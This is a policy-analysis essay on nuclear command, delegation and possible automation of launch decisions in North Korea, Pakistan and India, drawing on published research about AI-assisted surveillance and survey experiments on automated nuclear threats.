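Early use makes sense to a leader who mainly fears losing his weapons, because he expects the United States and South Korea to destroy more of them every day and thinks he may have only one chance to fire. A leader who mainly fears losing power believes that any nuclear use, however limited, would lead his enemies to destroy his government, so he waits as long as he can for the war to end some other way. Both plans need only a way to detect an attack that warrants retaliation and a simple order to fire, though crews must have assembled weapons much sooner for early use.

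How long Kim could wait before firing depends on how fast the enemy finds his launchers. Iran lost about 30% of its launchers in more than five weeks of bombing, or a little under 1% a day. At that rate, a force of 60 would still have about 42 launchers after 38 days. If AI-assisted searching raised the losses to 10% a day, only about 29 would remain after a week and one after 38 days. Even that rate would be far too slow for a disarming first strike, but AI could still make early nuclear use more likely by persuading a leader who had planned to wait that he had to fire in the first few days.

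The United States and South Korea would not know whether Kim planned to fire early or wait, and a sensible response to one plan could be disastrous if he had chosen the other. Attacking his missiles might provoke the launch they were trying to prevent if he had meant to wait, while holding back would leave him able to carry out an early strike.

Allied statements may also influence Kim's choice. In 2018 the United States declared that his government could not survive any use of nuclear weapons, which gives him a reason to wait and keep control himself. Public plans to destroy missiles before launch, such as South Korea's Kill Chain, give him a reason to fire early or loosen control. Smith and Bernstein suggest that the allies might prefer North Korea to combine late use with an automatic order, because this carries the least risk of accidents and unintended escalation. They rank nuclear war-fighting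 with pre-delegated or hybrid command among the most dangerous combinations. By this standard, making Kill Chain more convincing may push Kim towards the arrangements that are worst for South Korea.

### Whether the 2026 constitution changed anything in practice

The Institute for the Study of War says Article 89 is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. It suggests two motives. South Korea openly plans to strike North Korea's leaders as well as its missiles, and North Korea is spreading its nuclear weapons across more kinds of launcher, which makes them harder to control from one place. The Institute calls these preliminary steps and acknowledges that Kim's willingness to share authority in practice is unclear.

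38 North's *Quick Take*, published shortly after South Korea released the text, considers it highly probable that Article 89 changed nothing. It argues that plans for others to order retaliation have most likely existed for years, and that the 2022 law already contained them. On this view, the provision mainly reminds audiences at home and abroad that North Korea intends to retaliate if an enemy kills its leaders. IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from a South Korean foreign policy institute, similarly found little new in the 2022 law, because it mostly gathered what the government had already said and done that year.

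The Institute has the better argument about the text, because the wording did change. Under the 2022 law, the command organisation assists Kim, and Smith and Bernstein found nothing in that law to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor. Under Article 89, the same organisation can receive the authority to use nuclear weapons. 38 North can find this power in the 2022 law only by reading the clause on automatic retaliation as permission for someone else to decide, a reading Lee explicitly rejects as excessive.

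38 North may still be right about North Korea's actual practice. A government that feared a decapitation strike in 2022 had good reason to make secret arrangements for one, though no public evidence shows whether it did. Article 89 does not show that Kim has shared his authority since then, either. Its immediate effect is that his enemies can no longer assume from North Korea's published rules that killing him would leave nobody with the authority to fire. This could deter them from trying, but if they went ahead, they would have a stronger reason to attack the command organisation and the launchers at the same time, and the war would begin on a larger scale.

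### The killing of Iran's Supreme Leader

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening phase. Some press reports, including Militarnyi's *North Korea Enshrines Nuclear Retaliation if Kim Jong Un Assassinated*, later presented automatic retaliation as a new North Korean policy. In The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, the historian Andrei Lankov called Iran "the wake-up call". He argued that North Korea had seen how efficiently the attacks removed most of Iran's leadership, but accepted that automatic retaliation may already have been North Korean policy.

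North Korea published the clause on automatic retaliation in September 2022, almost three and a half years before the Iran war, so the war cannot be the origin of that policy. Experts at the time interpreted the clause as a response to the fear of decapitation strikes, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. South Korea and the United States had already rehearsed such strikes in joint exercises. North Korea wrote its nuclear force policy into the constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023).

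The sentence about delegation in Article 89 is harder to date. It does not appear in the 2023 version of the constitution, and 38 North believes the released text combines changes from several parliamentary sessions since 2021, so North Korea could have added it at any session between the 2023 version and March 2026. Parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, a little over three weeks after the war began, so the drafters had time to respond to Khamenei's killing, but only the last few weeks of that period came after it. One motive the Institute for the Study of War suggests, the spread of nuclear weapons across more launchers, also predates the war. Kim presented the 50 rocket launchers about ten days before it started.

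Khamenei's death may still have changed how Kim sees his own position. It showed that the United States and Israel were willing and able to find and kill a head of state at the start of a war. Kim could reasonably conclude that he might get no warning, so he could rely less on sending a launch order himself and would find pre-delegation more attractive. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence of what the United States would risk against a country that has them. North Korean state media have reached the more reassuring conclusion that a "nuclear shield and sword" protected the country from a similar operation, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. Kim may believe both that his weapons make an attack unlikely and that he would probably die in the first hours if one came. He would then have reason to relax in peacetime but loosen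 control quickly once a crisis began.

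## Pakistan's and India's nuclear doctrine and command

India promises in its official doctrine not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan refuses to make that promise. India has much larger conventional forces and could expect to win a long war without nuclear weapons, so Pakistan threatens nuclear use to deter such a war. Since 2001 each country has repeatedly changed its plans or weapons to counter the other's.

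Clary and Narang trace the contest between India and Pakistan in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019). After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its whole army against Pakistan but did not invade, and Pakistan's president boasted that he had defeated India without a war. In January 2003 India published a summary of its nuclear doctrine, which promised massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. Its army also devised a plan, Cold Start, for quick, limited attacks that would not need weeks of mobilisation. When militants killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India's leaders judged the plan too likely to provoke nuclear use. In 2011 Pakistan made the plan even riskier by testing the Nasr, a very short-range missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead against an invading army.

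### Pakistan's thresholds and short-range weapons

Pakistan has not published a full nuclear doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds came in 2002 from Khalid Kidwai, the general who then managed the arsenal. He told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India did any of the following:

- conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory
- destroyed a large part of its army or air force
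- strangled its economy
- destabilised it politically or caused large-scale internal subversion.

Kidwai did not say how much territory or how many aircraft would count as "a large part". This vagueness gives India a reason to stop early, but India could also cross a threshold without knowing it.

The Nasr makes the threat of early use more believable and the weapons harder to control. Its range is only about 60 km, so an Indian armoured force advancing 20 km a day could overrun a launcher's position within three days of coming into range. To make the launchers useful, Pakistan would have to move them out of their garrisons early and move their warheads out of central storage. If Pakistan waits, India may destroy the launchers in their garrisons or cut the roads. If Pakistan moves them early, officers near the front will hold complete nuclear weapons while India jams their radios and shells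 their positions. Pakistan would then have a stronger reason to consider pre-delegating launch authority to those officers.

Even a small risk per launcher adds up. If each deployed launcher had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of an accident, a theft or an unauthorised launch, deploying 24 launchers for ten days would carry about a 21% chance of at least one such event.

Firing a Nasr battlefield missile could also endanger the rest of Pakistan's arsenal. Clary and Narang point out that these missiles do not threaten Indian cities, so India would worry most about the longer-range missiles that do.

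### Who controls Pakistan's weapons

Pakistan's National Command Authority, a body of ministers and senior officers chaired by the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) is its secretariat and manages the arsenal day to day. Saima Afzal, a Pakistani researcher writing in Asia Times, describes the system as "assertive", meaning that decisions come from the top and no single office can act alone. The system is meant to solve the "always–never dilemma" of ensuring that weapons are always available when leaders properly order their use and never go off otherwise.

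The military had great influence over this system long before the recent reforms. Khan (2024) writes that a 2010 law gave the SPD and the joint military headquarters authority over all nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf, both legally and in practice. The army has staged four coups, and no elected prime minister has completed a five-year term, according to an Al Jazeera article in Dominican Republic Post, *Why Pakistan overhauled its military command structure after five decades* (2026).

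Pakistan reorganised its high command in November 2025 by amending its constitution. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) abolishes the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who coordinated the three services. It makes the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also the Chief of Defence Forces. It creates a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on Munir's recommendation.

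| Function | Before the 2025 changes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision on nuclear use | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | The same |
| Top military adviser on the authority | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee | Army chief, as Chief of Defence Forces |
| Control of nuclear forces | Separate army, navy and air force commands, with the SPD coordinating | One National Strategic Command under an army general |
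| Secretariat | SPD | SPD |
| Conventional long-range missiles | No separate command | Army Rocket Force Command |

Pakistan's Press Information Department (2026) announced the appointment of the first commander, General Aamer Raza, on 24 July 2026. Two retired Indian generals writing in The Quint (2026) note that he had run the army's general staff but had never served in the SPD or the army's nuclear command. The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) gives the commander a renewable three-year term and bars courts from questioning the appointment.

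Afzal argues that none of this transfers the authority to use nuclear weapons. She was answering Haleema Saadia and Ali Mustafa, who had written in *Foreign Policy* that the amendment upended Pakistan's nuclear command and removed a neutral bridge between the services. In her view, Parliament only had to bring the 2010 law into line with the new offices, which it did in August 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the abolished chairman with the Chief of Defence Forces, adds the new commander as a member, and keeps the prime minister as chair. The Senate also passed it, according to News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026).

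Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) takes the opposite view, that Munir will exercise full command over the SPD. It also notes that removing him takes a two-thirds vote in parliament, while removing a prime minister takes a simple majority. The amendment gives this protection to field marshals, so a successor without that rank would not have it. The retired generals in The Quint go further and predict that civilian oversight will become "strictly informational", but their only evidence is the new structure.

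Afzal is right about who has the legal authority, as the 2026 bill confirms, but Chatham House better explains who would shape the decision. Munir now sits on the National Command Authority, recommends the officer who controls the nuclear forces, and directs any conventional war. The old chairman usually came from the army too, but he could give the prime minister a second military opinion. If Pakistan were losing a conventional war, the general directing it would now also be the main source of advice on whether to use nuclear weapons.

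An analysis in South Asian Voices argues that Pakistan's new single chain of command lowers the risk of inadvertent escalation by services acting separately. But an attacker would also have to kill or cut off fewer people to disable it. Clary and Narang note that the headquarters of all three services, the joint staff and the SPD lie within 150 km of the border, a distance a ballistic missile can cover in roughly three minutes. Neither the amendment nor the 2026 bill names anyone to take over if a strike killed both the prime minister and Munir.

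Pakistan created the Army Rocket Force Command after the May 2025 conflict to strike deep into India with conventional missiles. The South Asian Voices article predicts that it will reduce reliance on battlefield nuclear weapons and keep conventional and nuclear forces apart. But an Indian radar operator would not be able to tell whether an incoming missile was conventional or nuclear. India would also have good reason to hunt the rocket force's launchers from the first day of a war, and might hit nuclear ones by mistake.

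### India's no-first-use policy and civilian control

Under its 2003 doctrine, India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, although it keeps the option of using them in response to a chemical or biological attack. Only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. The government also said in 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, but not who was in them. These alternate chains make a decapitation strike on New Delhi less attractive.

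India has traditionally protected civilian control by storing its warheads apart from its missiles, so an unauthorised launch would need the help of several organisations. A country that plans to absorb a first strike before retaliating can accept the delay in assembling its weapons if enough of them survive.

Two newer kinds of weapon fit this arrangement poorly. One is the canister missile, which is carried in and launched from a sealed tube. The tube protects the missile from weather and handling, making it practical to keep a warhead attached for long periods. India had no land-based ballistic missiles of this kind in 2003 but had some by 2018. Crews can move and fire them quickly, which makes them harder to destroy but would also help India strike first. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India still stores nearly all its warheads separately, which suggests that it has so far made little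 use of canisters to keep warheads attached.

A missile submarine patrols with fully assembled nuclear weapons, so civilian control depends on codes, procedures and the radio link. India's first missile submarine, the *Arihant*, needed major repairs after an accident in 2017 and made its first deterrent patrol in 2018. Its missiles have a range of about 750 km, so from Indian waters they can reach Pakistan but no large Chinese city. India wants submarines mainly as a secure deterrent against China, but the *Arihant* added to the forces facing Pakistan.

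### Whether India is acquiring counterforce options

Clary and Narang argue that India is deliberately developing the ability to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons. They reason that if Pakistan used a Nasr, its short-range nuclear missile, against Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, few people would believe that India would kill millions of civilians in reply. A limited nuclear reply would be more believable, but Pakistan could answer it by destroying Indian cities. Some Indian officials may therefore prefer to attack Pakistan's few dozen long-range nuclear systems and intercept whatever survives. Pakistan, expecting this, would have reason to fire everything at the start, which would push India to strike first.

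Former Indian officials keep looking for exceptions to the country's policy of no first use. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 of a "potential gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy launch was imminent. B.S. Nagal, a retired general who once commanded India's nuclear forces, openly favoured striking first and wrote that India would need to detect, identify, track and destroy Pakistan's weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather. Military planners hope AI-assisted surveillance will provide nearly the same capabilities.

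India's equipment has also improved. Between 2003 and 2018, the resolution of its best imaging satellite improved from 5.8 metres to 0.65 metres. A 10-metre launcher would have been about two pixels long in the older images and about fifteen in the newer ones, enough for recognition software to work with. India also acquired radar satellites, accurate cruise missiles and missile defences.

Rajagopalan (2020), in *India and Counterforce*, disputes both Clary and Narang's evidence and their conclusion. They sometimes describe India as tempted by counterforce and sometimes as consciously pursuing it, and these claims need different evidence. Hitting some of Pakistan's nuclear forces in retaliation would be consistent with India's doctrine, but a first strike would violate it. Retired officers who call for a new policy also imply that the old one is still in force.

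Rajagopalan's case is strongest on what officials said. Clary and Narang cite a 2010 speech in which Menon appeared to limit no first use to states without nuclear weapons. Rajagopalan replies that the phrase makes no sense, because any nuclear attack on such a state would be a first use, and that the foreign ministry has since corrected the transcript. Menon also defended no first use in interviews in 2016, and has said that three official reviews since 2003 endorsed it. But this does not remove the gray area in Menon's book, because he could sincerely support the policy and still think that it allows an exception when an attack is about to begin.

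The size of India's arsenal is a further objection. Rajagopalan noted in 2020 that India had fewer warheads than Pakistan and had to reserve many of them for China. India now has more than Pakistan, about 190 to 170, but the need to reserve many for China still matters. If India reserved 100 for China and aimed two at each target in Pakistan, it could attack only 45 targets.

Even with enough warheads, a first strike would probably fail. If India had a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, independent of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be about 0.5%, and on average five would survive. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and India had a 50% chance of intercepting each missile, the chance that none got through would still be only about 8%. In a policy brief on their research, Clary and Narang (2019) call India "far from" being able to carry out counterforce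 strikes on Pakistan's nuclear forces. They argue that merely pursuing this ability is dangerous, because Pakistan has to plan for the possibility that India will succeed.

Pakistan's planners can see India's satellites and missiles but cannot verify its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They have more reason to doubt that promise because India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, suggested in 2019 that it might not survive a change in circumstances. Even if India's doctrine stayed the same, AI could increase the pressure on Pakistan by making Indian surveillance look good enough to find most Pakistani launchers. Sethi warns that states that fall behind in military AI may turn to "asymmetric escalation", threatening early nuclear use against a stronger opponent. Pakistan already does this, so it is more likely to respond by dispersing its nuclear forces earlier and loosening control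 over them.

### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war and answer with the "complete spectrum" of its national power. Pakistan was hinting at nuclear weapons with this wording, and the dispute related to Kidwai's threshold of economic strangulation.

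On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft. The two sides then exchanged artillery fire and drone attacks while fabricated videos spread online. On 10 May India fired missiles at air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases with conventional missiles and drones.

Some of India's targets were close to nuclear or command sites. Nur Khan air base is in Rawalpindi, a few kilometres from the SPD's headquarters. Sargodha air base is near the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan once tested nuclear designs without a nuclear explosion and where some analysts suspect it stores weapons. India's air force denied hitting the hills. Kristensen and Korda concluded that several of the bases India did hit probably have nuclear roles.

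Pakistan's clearest nuclear signal came that morning, when its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Later that day the defence minister said no meeting had taken place. Pakistan may have made the announcement to bring in the United States, whose officials were already calling both governments. A ceasefire began that afternoon. President Trump announced it first and took credit for it, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed to it directly. Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would not give in to nuclear blackmail.

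The conflict counts against the idea that any attack on a weaker state's nuclear-capable bases will provoke nuclear use. But Pakistan lost only a small part of its air force and some buildings, and India sent no troops across the border. Pakistan is also thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, so damaging an air base would not necessarily destroy any of them. A longer campaign against launchers, with warheads already in the field, would test Pakistan's restraint much more severely.

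Each side may also have drawn lessons that make the next crisis more dangerous. India used missiles and aircraft, avoiding the ground invasion that the Nasr was built to stop, and may conclude it has more room to attack than it once thought. Pakistan has responded by setting up its rocket force. Arun Sahgal, a retired Indian brigadier, says in StratNews Global's *Pakistan Sets Up National Strategic Command, All Nukes Under One Umbrella* that India must prepare for at least two or three rounds of escalation next time. He also dismisses Pakistan's nuclear threats as "a sham". If many Indian planners share that view, they could miss a real warning.

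### Military AI and the stray BrahMos missile

Both countries are openly adopting AI for conventional war and training people to use it. In 2022 India's defence ministry presented 75 AI products for its armed forces, including surveillance systems and autonomous vehicles. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, notes that India's 2018 land warfare doctrine calls for bringing AI into its forces. According to CISS, Pakistan's army held a course on AI in electronic warfare in 2020 and opened a centre for emerging technologies in 2022. These sources do not measure how well the AI works or connect it to nuclear command.

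CISS suggests that AI-assisted early warning could lead India to launch its weapons before incoming missiles land. It cites no Indian programme or order for doing so, and such a policy would be difficult to combine with storing warheads separately from missiles. The more plausible near-term concern is that AI will help India's satellites and drones find Pakistani launchers.

CISS also illustrates the danger of automation with India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile from Sirsa on 9 March 2022. The missile, which carried no warhead, flew 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. India first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. There is no evidence that AI contributed.

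The BrahMos is supersonic, so Pakistan had only a few minutes to work out what was happening. A Russian defence official has said the missile can carry a nuclear warhead, although as of 2018 India's nuclear command had not officially given it that role. Pakistani officers had reason to doubt that they were under attack, because only one missile was fired and it was peacetime, and Pakistan did not fire back. CISS argues that an automated air defence system with authority to respond might have retaliated. That would depend on its design, since a system set to respond only to several incoming missiles would not have fired. The same missile would have been much harder to dismiss on 10 May 2025, when Indian missiles were already hitting Pakistani air bases.

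## Delegating or automating the decision to launch

The always–never dilemma, a concept from the American political scientist Peter Feaver, is hard to solve because a safeguard against an unwanted launch can also block a wanted one. Requiring a code from the capital stops a rebellious officer from firing a missile, but it also stops a loyal crew from firing after an attack has cut communications with the capital.

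Specialists call safeguards against unauthorised use "negative control" and the arrangements that make weapons usable when needed "positive control". The best-known safeguard is the permissive action link, a lock built into the warhead that requires a code and allows only a few tries. Narang (2019) notes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that such locks only delay unauthorised use. States with fewer resources can use simpler safeguards, such as requiring several people to act together.

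Feaver distinguished two ways of balancing these kinds of control. Under assertive control, only the leadership can launch, so weapons stay unused if contact is lost. Under delegative control, the people holding the weapons can fire them without the leadership, so a decapitation strike does not prevent retaliation. In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992), Feaver wrote that reliable data on new nuclear states' command systems were scarce, and proposed a general framework for working out what would shape those systems. Much analysis of North Korea and Pakistan still depends on this kind of reasoning.

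### When control passes to the crews

Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives the people holding its weapons the physical ability to fire them, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. A crew with an assembled, unlocked missile has that ability even if the leader has never given the crew authority in advance to use it.

| When crews gain the ability to fire | Narang's examples | Main danger |
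|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | The United States in the Cold War; British missile submarines | Complacency, and a small risk that adds up over years |
| Early in a crisis | Probably Pakistan and North Korea | A mistaken or unauthorised launch under the stress of war |
| In the middle of a war, if at all | Israel in the 1970s; South Africa's plans in the 1980s | Acting too late to bring in outside help |
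| Late in a war, perhaps after a nuclear attack | China, as of 2019 | Weapons that never receive the order |

States that wait until late in a war to delegate the ability to launch need communications that they expect to survive a nuclear attack. Pakistan and North Korea probably lack that confidence. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command. An enemy would probably jam that network as soon as a crisis began, so Kim Jong Un would have good reason to give crews the ability to fire when he gave the order to assemble their weapons.

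Pakistan could delegate authority to launch its Nasr missiles, which may have few physical locks, when India's army mobilised and Pakistani crews readied them. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that Pakistan must design this part of its force to remain usable if communications fail. Narang warns that Pakistan could then have ten red lines, one for each brigadier who has a Nasr battery and must judge alone whether the Indian advance threatens the state's existence.

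Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving lower-level commanders, early in a crisis, the ability to launch nuclear weapons makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side formally crosses a red line. The steps that make weapons ready also weaken the safeguards against unwanted use. Narang points out that this danger may discourage an invasion. But that benefit ends once an invasion begins, and the danger lasts as long as the weapons are in the field.

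### How fear of decapitation favours pre-delegation

Suppose a leader thinks a decapitation strike would have a 60% chance of preventing retaliation under central control, but only a 10% chance if ten commanders could fire on their own authority. Suppose also that each commander has a 2% chance of launching by mistake during the crisis. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is then about 18%. If the leader considers a mistaken launch as bad as a failure to retaliate, delegating that authority in advance makes sense once the chance of a decapitation strike exceeds about 37%.

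In peacetime the leader would probably put that chance far below 37%, but in a war the estimate could rise above it within hours. AI could also lower the threshold. If better surveillance convinced the leader that central control would fail 90% of the time, pre-delegation would make sense once the chance passed about 23%. Horowitz adds that AI may speed up conventional warfare so much that governments fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could encourage both pre-delegation and launching on warning.

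Kim Jong Un often replaces his senior commanders, and giving ten generals the power to use nuclear weapons could look as dangerous to him as an American attack. An automated system might seem to offer a way to retaliate after his death without giving any general that power while he is alive.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a system for delegating the decision to launch, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked once someone had activated it. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the leadership. If it did not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

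Horowitz's essay gives a slightly different sequence, in which Perimeter notified the General Staff and waited for a reply. If none came, it gave launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that transmitted the launch order. Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It may still be active in some form.

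It is also unclear how much choice the last human in the chain had. If that official could decide not to fire, the machine only activated authority delegated in advance, but if the official's only job was to pass on an order, Perimeter was close to an automated launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz call it "semi-autonomous", which covers both possibilities. Either way, it followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so a state would not need modern AI to build something similar.

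North Korea, however, would need a different trigger from Perimeter's, which relied on detecting the distinctive traces of nuclear explosions. Kim also has to fear a conventional strike on his bunker, which would produce no nuclear radiation. Seismic sensors would be little help, because in a war they would pick up many ordinary explosions. A North Korean system would therefore have to rely heavily on silence from the leadership, which jamming, a power cut or a coup could also cause. If harmless faults broke the link on 2% of days, a system triggered by silence alone would have about a 45% chance of a false alarm within 30 days. Requiring several hours of silence would reduce false alarms but give the enemy more time to destroy the launchers.

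### Why insecure states and autocrats might automate

Horowitz thinks a state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may accept an unreliable automated system in return for speed or endurance, while a state that expects enough of them to survive can keep slower, more familiar procedures. He says North Korea, and "even Pakistan", might find automation relatively tempting.

Most of the evidence so far comes from larger powers. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of nuclear command, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Horowitz links Russia's interest to its perceived conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But Russia has thousands of warheads, so its case is better evidence that automation is linked to conventional weakness than that it is linked to having a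 vulnerable nuclear force.

The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might secretly oppose them and refuse an order to fire. Horowitz suggests that such rulers may see algorithms as a way to reduce the number of people needed to carry out a launch. This argument fits Kim's one-man rule well but Pakistan poorly, because the army there already dominates the nuclear forces and has less reason to replace its officers with machines. India's civilian leaders also have less need for automation, because they already guard against unauthorised launches by storing warheads separately.

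Even with an automated system, Kim would have to trust the engineers who wrote its software, the technicians who maintained its sensors and the guards who protected the switch that turned it on. Any of them could disable or misuse the system. Horowitz also observes that many autocrats divide military power among rival organisations to prevent coups, and a centralised launch system would undo some of that protection.

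### Three stages of trust in a new technology

Horowitz describes how trust in a technology can change over time. In the first stage, people expect more of it than it can deliver, and automation bias is a serious danger. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly forces after trusting their system's mistaken identifications.

Disappointment can then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology improves but people still avoid it. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. In nuclear command, a trust gap could lead a government to reject software that would have exposed a false alarm. In the third stage, people learn from experience to expect only what the technology can do.

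The greatest danger comes when leaders are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Slow progress would make deployment less likely, while very fast progress might fix the flaws first. But leaders can learn little about an automated launch system from experience, because nobody can test it against a real nuclear attack. Years without an accident would not show that the system would recognise an attack. North Korea may find it especially hard to fix the flaws, because an engineer who doubts a system that Kim has praised has good reason to keep quiet.

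### Why leaders and militaries might refuse

Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders usually want to decide for themselves whether to escalate a conflict, so they avoid committing in advance. A ruler who has automated retaliation may be unable to stop it after a false alarm or during negotiations. This should matter a great deal to Kim, because his political system depends on him alone making such decisions.

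Militaries also want weapons that work and remain under their control. AI is hard to validate in critical systems, which is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Even armed forces that fear decapitation may therefore decide against full automation. Governments have long planned for using nuclear weapons in wars that are going badly, so the prospect of a fast conventional defeat need not push them into a new, riskier arrangement.

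These reasons are stronger for the United States than for North Korea. American commanders can reject an unreliable system and still be able to retaliate, because their submarines would survive a first strike. North Korean commanders would have to compare it with a command system that might not survive the first hour. Kim could also keep some control by leaving the system off until a crisis, as the Soviet Union reportedly could with Perimeter. But he would then be relying on it when jamming, explosions and broken communications were most likely to cause errors.

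### Whether automated threats are more believable

A leader can make a threat more frightening by giving up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear threat has a similar effect, because a computer will carry out a suicidal threat unless its programming prevents it.

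They tested this idea with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans control the launch, and in the other, an AI system fires automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order.

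In the first survey, in September 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to one version or the other. In the second, in February 2024, they questioned about 1,060 people and removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. An earlier draft of the research, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives the MPs' answers in more detail.

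| Question | Public, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons if NATO defies the threat? | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without; not a significant difference |
| Should Britain join NATO in defying it? | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without | Support about 9 points lower with automation |
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons by mistake? | Over 13 points higher with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without; not a significant difference |

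In the second public survey, automation also made the threat more credible but had no statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the rise in credibility among the public at over 13 points in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks. That figure probably comes from the second survey, since the article mentions a sample of over 1,000.

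The MPs became more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or expected voters to forgive them more readily for giving in to such an unusual threat. The experiment did not test either explanation. The effect was also modest: nine percentage points is a net change of about ten MPs out of 117, and the average answer moved by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. Replacing a vague warning with an explicit nuclear threat under human control moved it by 0.39.

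In a real crisis, the target would also have to believe that the automated system existed. In the survey scenarios, intelligence agencies confirmed that it did. In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that verification would be extremely difficult, because no government is likely to show an enemy its source code. If only a quarter of the public believed the claim, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point increase would fall to about 3 points.

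Another reason the experiments are weaker evidence about North Korea is that they measured whether people thought Russia would be willing to carry out a threat in support of an invasion. An enemy planning to kill Kim would mainly doubt whether North Korea could still retaliate. Automation might reduce that doubt, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this could appeal to leaders without a secure second strike, but they did not test it.

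Kim could try to get some of the benefit of automating launch by falsely claiming to have done it. Schwartz and Horowitz think such claims may be more believable from autocrats known to distrust their armed forces, and from leaders who are losing a war. If his enemies thought the system might be real, they might hesitate to attack. But in a war they might also try to destroy its sensors and transmitters, and North Korea could take that for the start of a disarming strike.

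### What is known about North Korea's military AI

38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* reports that North Korea is experimenting with autonomous systems and attack drones, and that some of this work is at an early stage. The article also forecasts that North Korea will experiment with AI-based command structures for its strategic forces, but it offers no evidence that such a programme already exists. Narang likewise mentions a North Korean "dead hand" only as something Kim might reasonably choose.

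The best-documented North Korean uses of AI are in fraud and hacking. North Korean IT workers get remote jobs abroad under false identities, using language models to write applications and answer interview questions. An investigator watched one worker copy the subtitles of a live interview into a model and read back its answers. About 20 other companies contacted the same worker that day about AI jobs. Some workers also have permission to steal their employers' technology. New AI research units, including one under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency, are reportedly opening near the universities that train these workers.

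Stolen knowledge could help North Korea build better drones and recognition software despite sanctions. But the theft is weak evidence of progress towards automated launch, which depends more on reliable sensors and communications than on sophisticated software. Kim's claim that AI improves the accuracy of his 600 mm rockets is about guidance after launch, so it is not evidence of who or what would decide to fire them.

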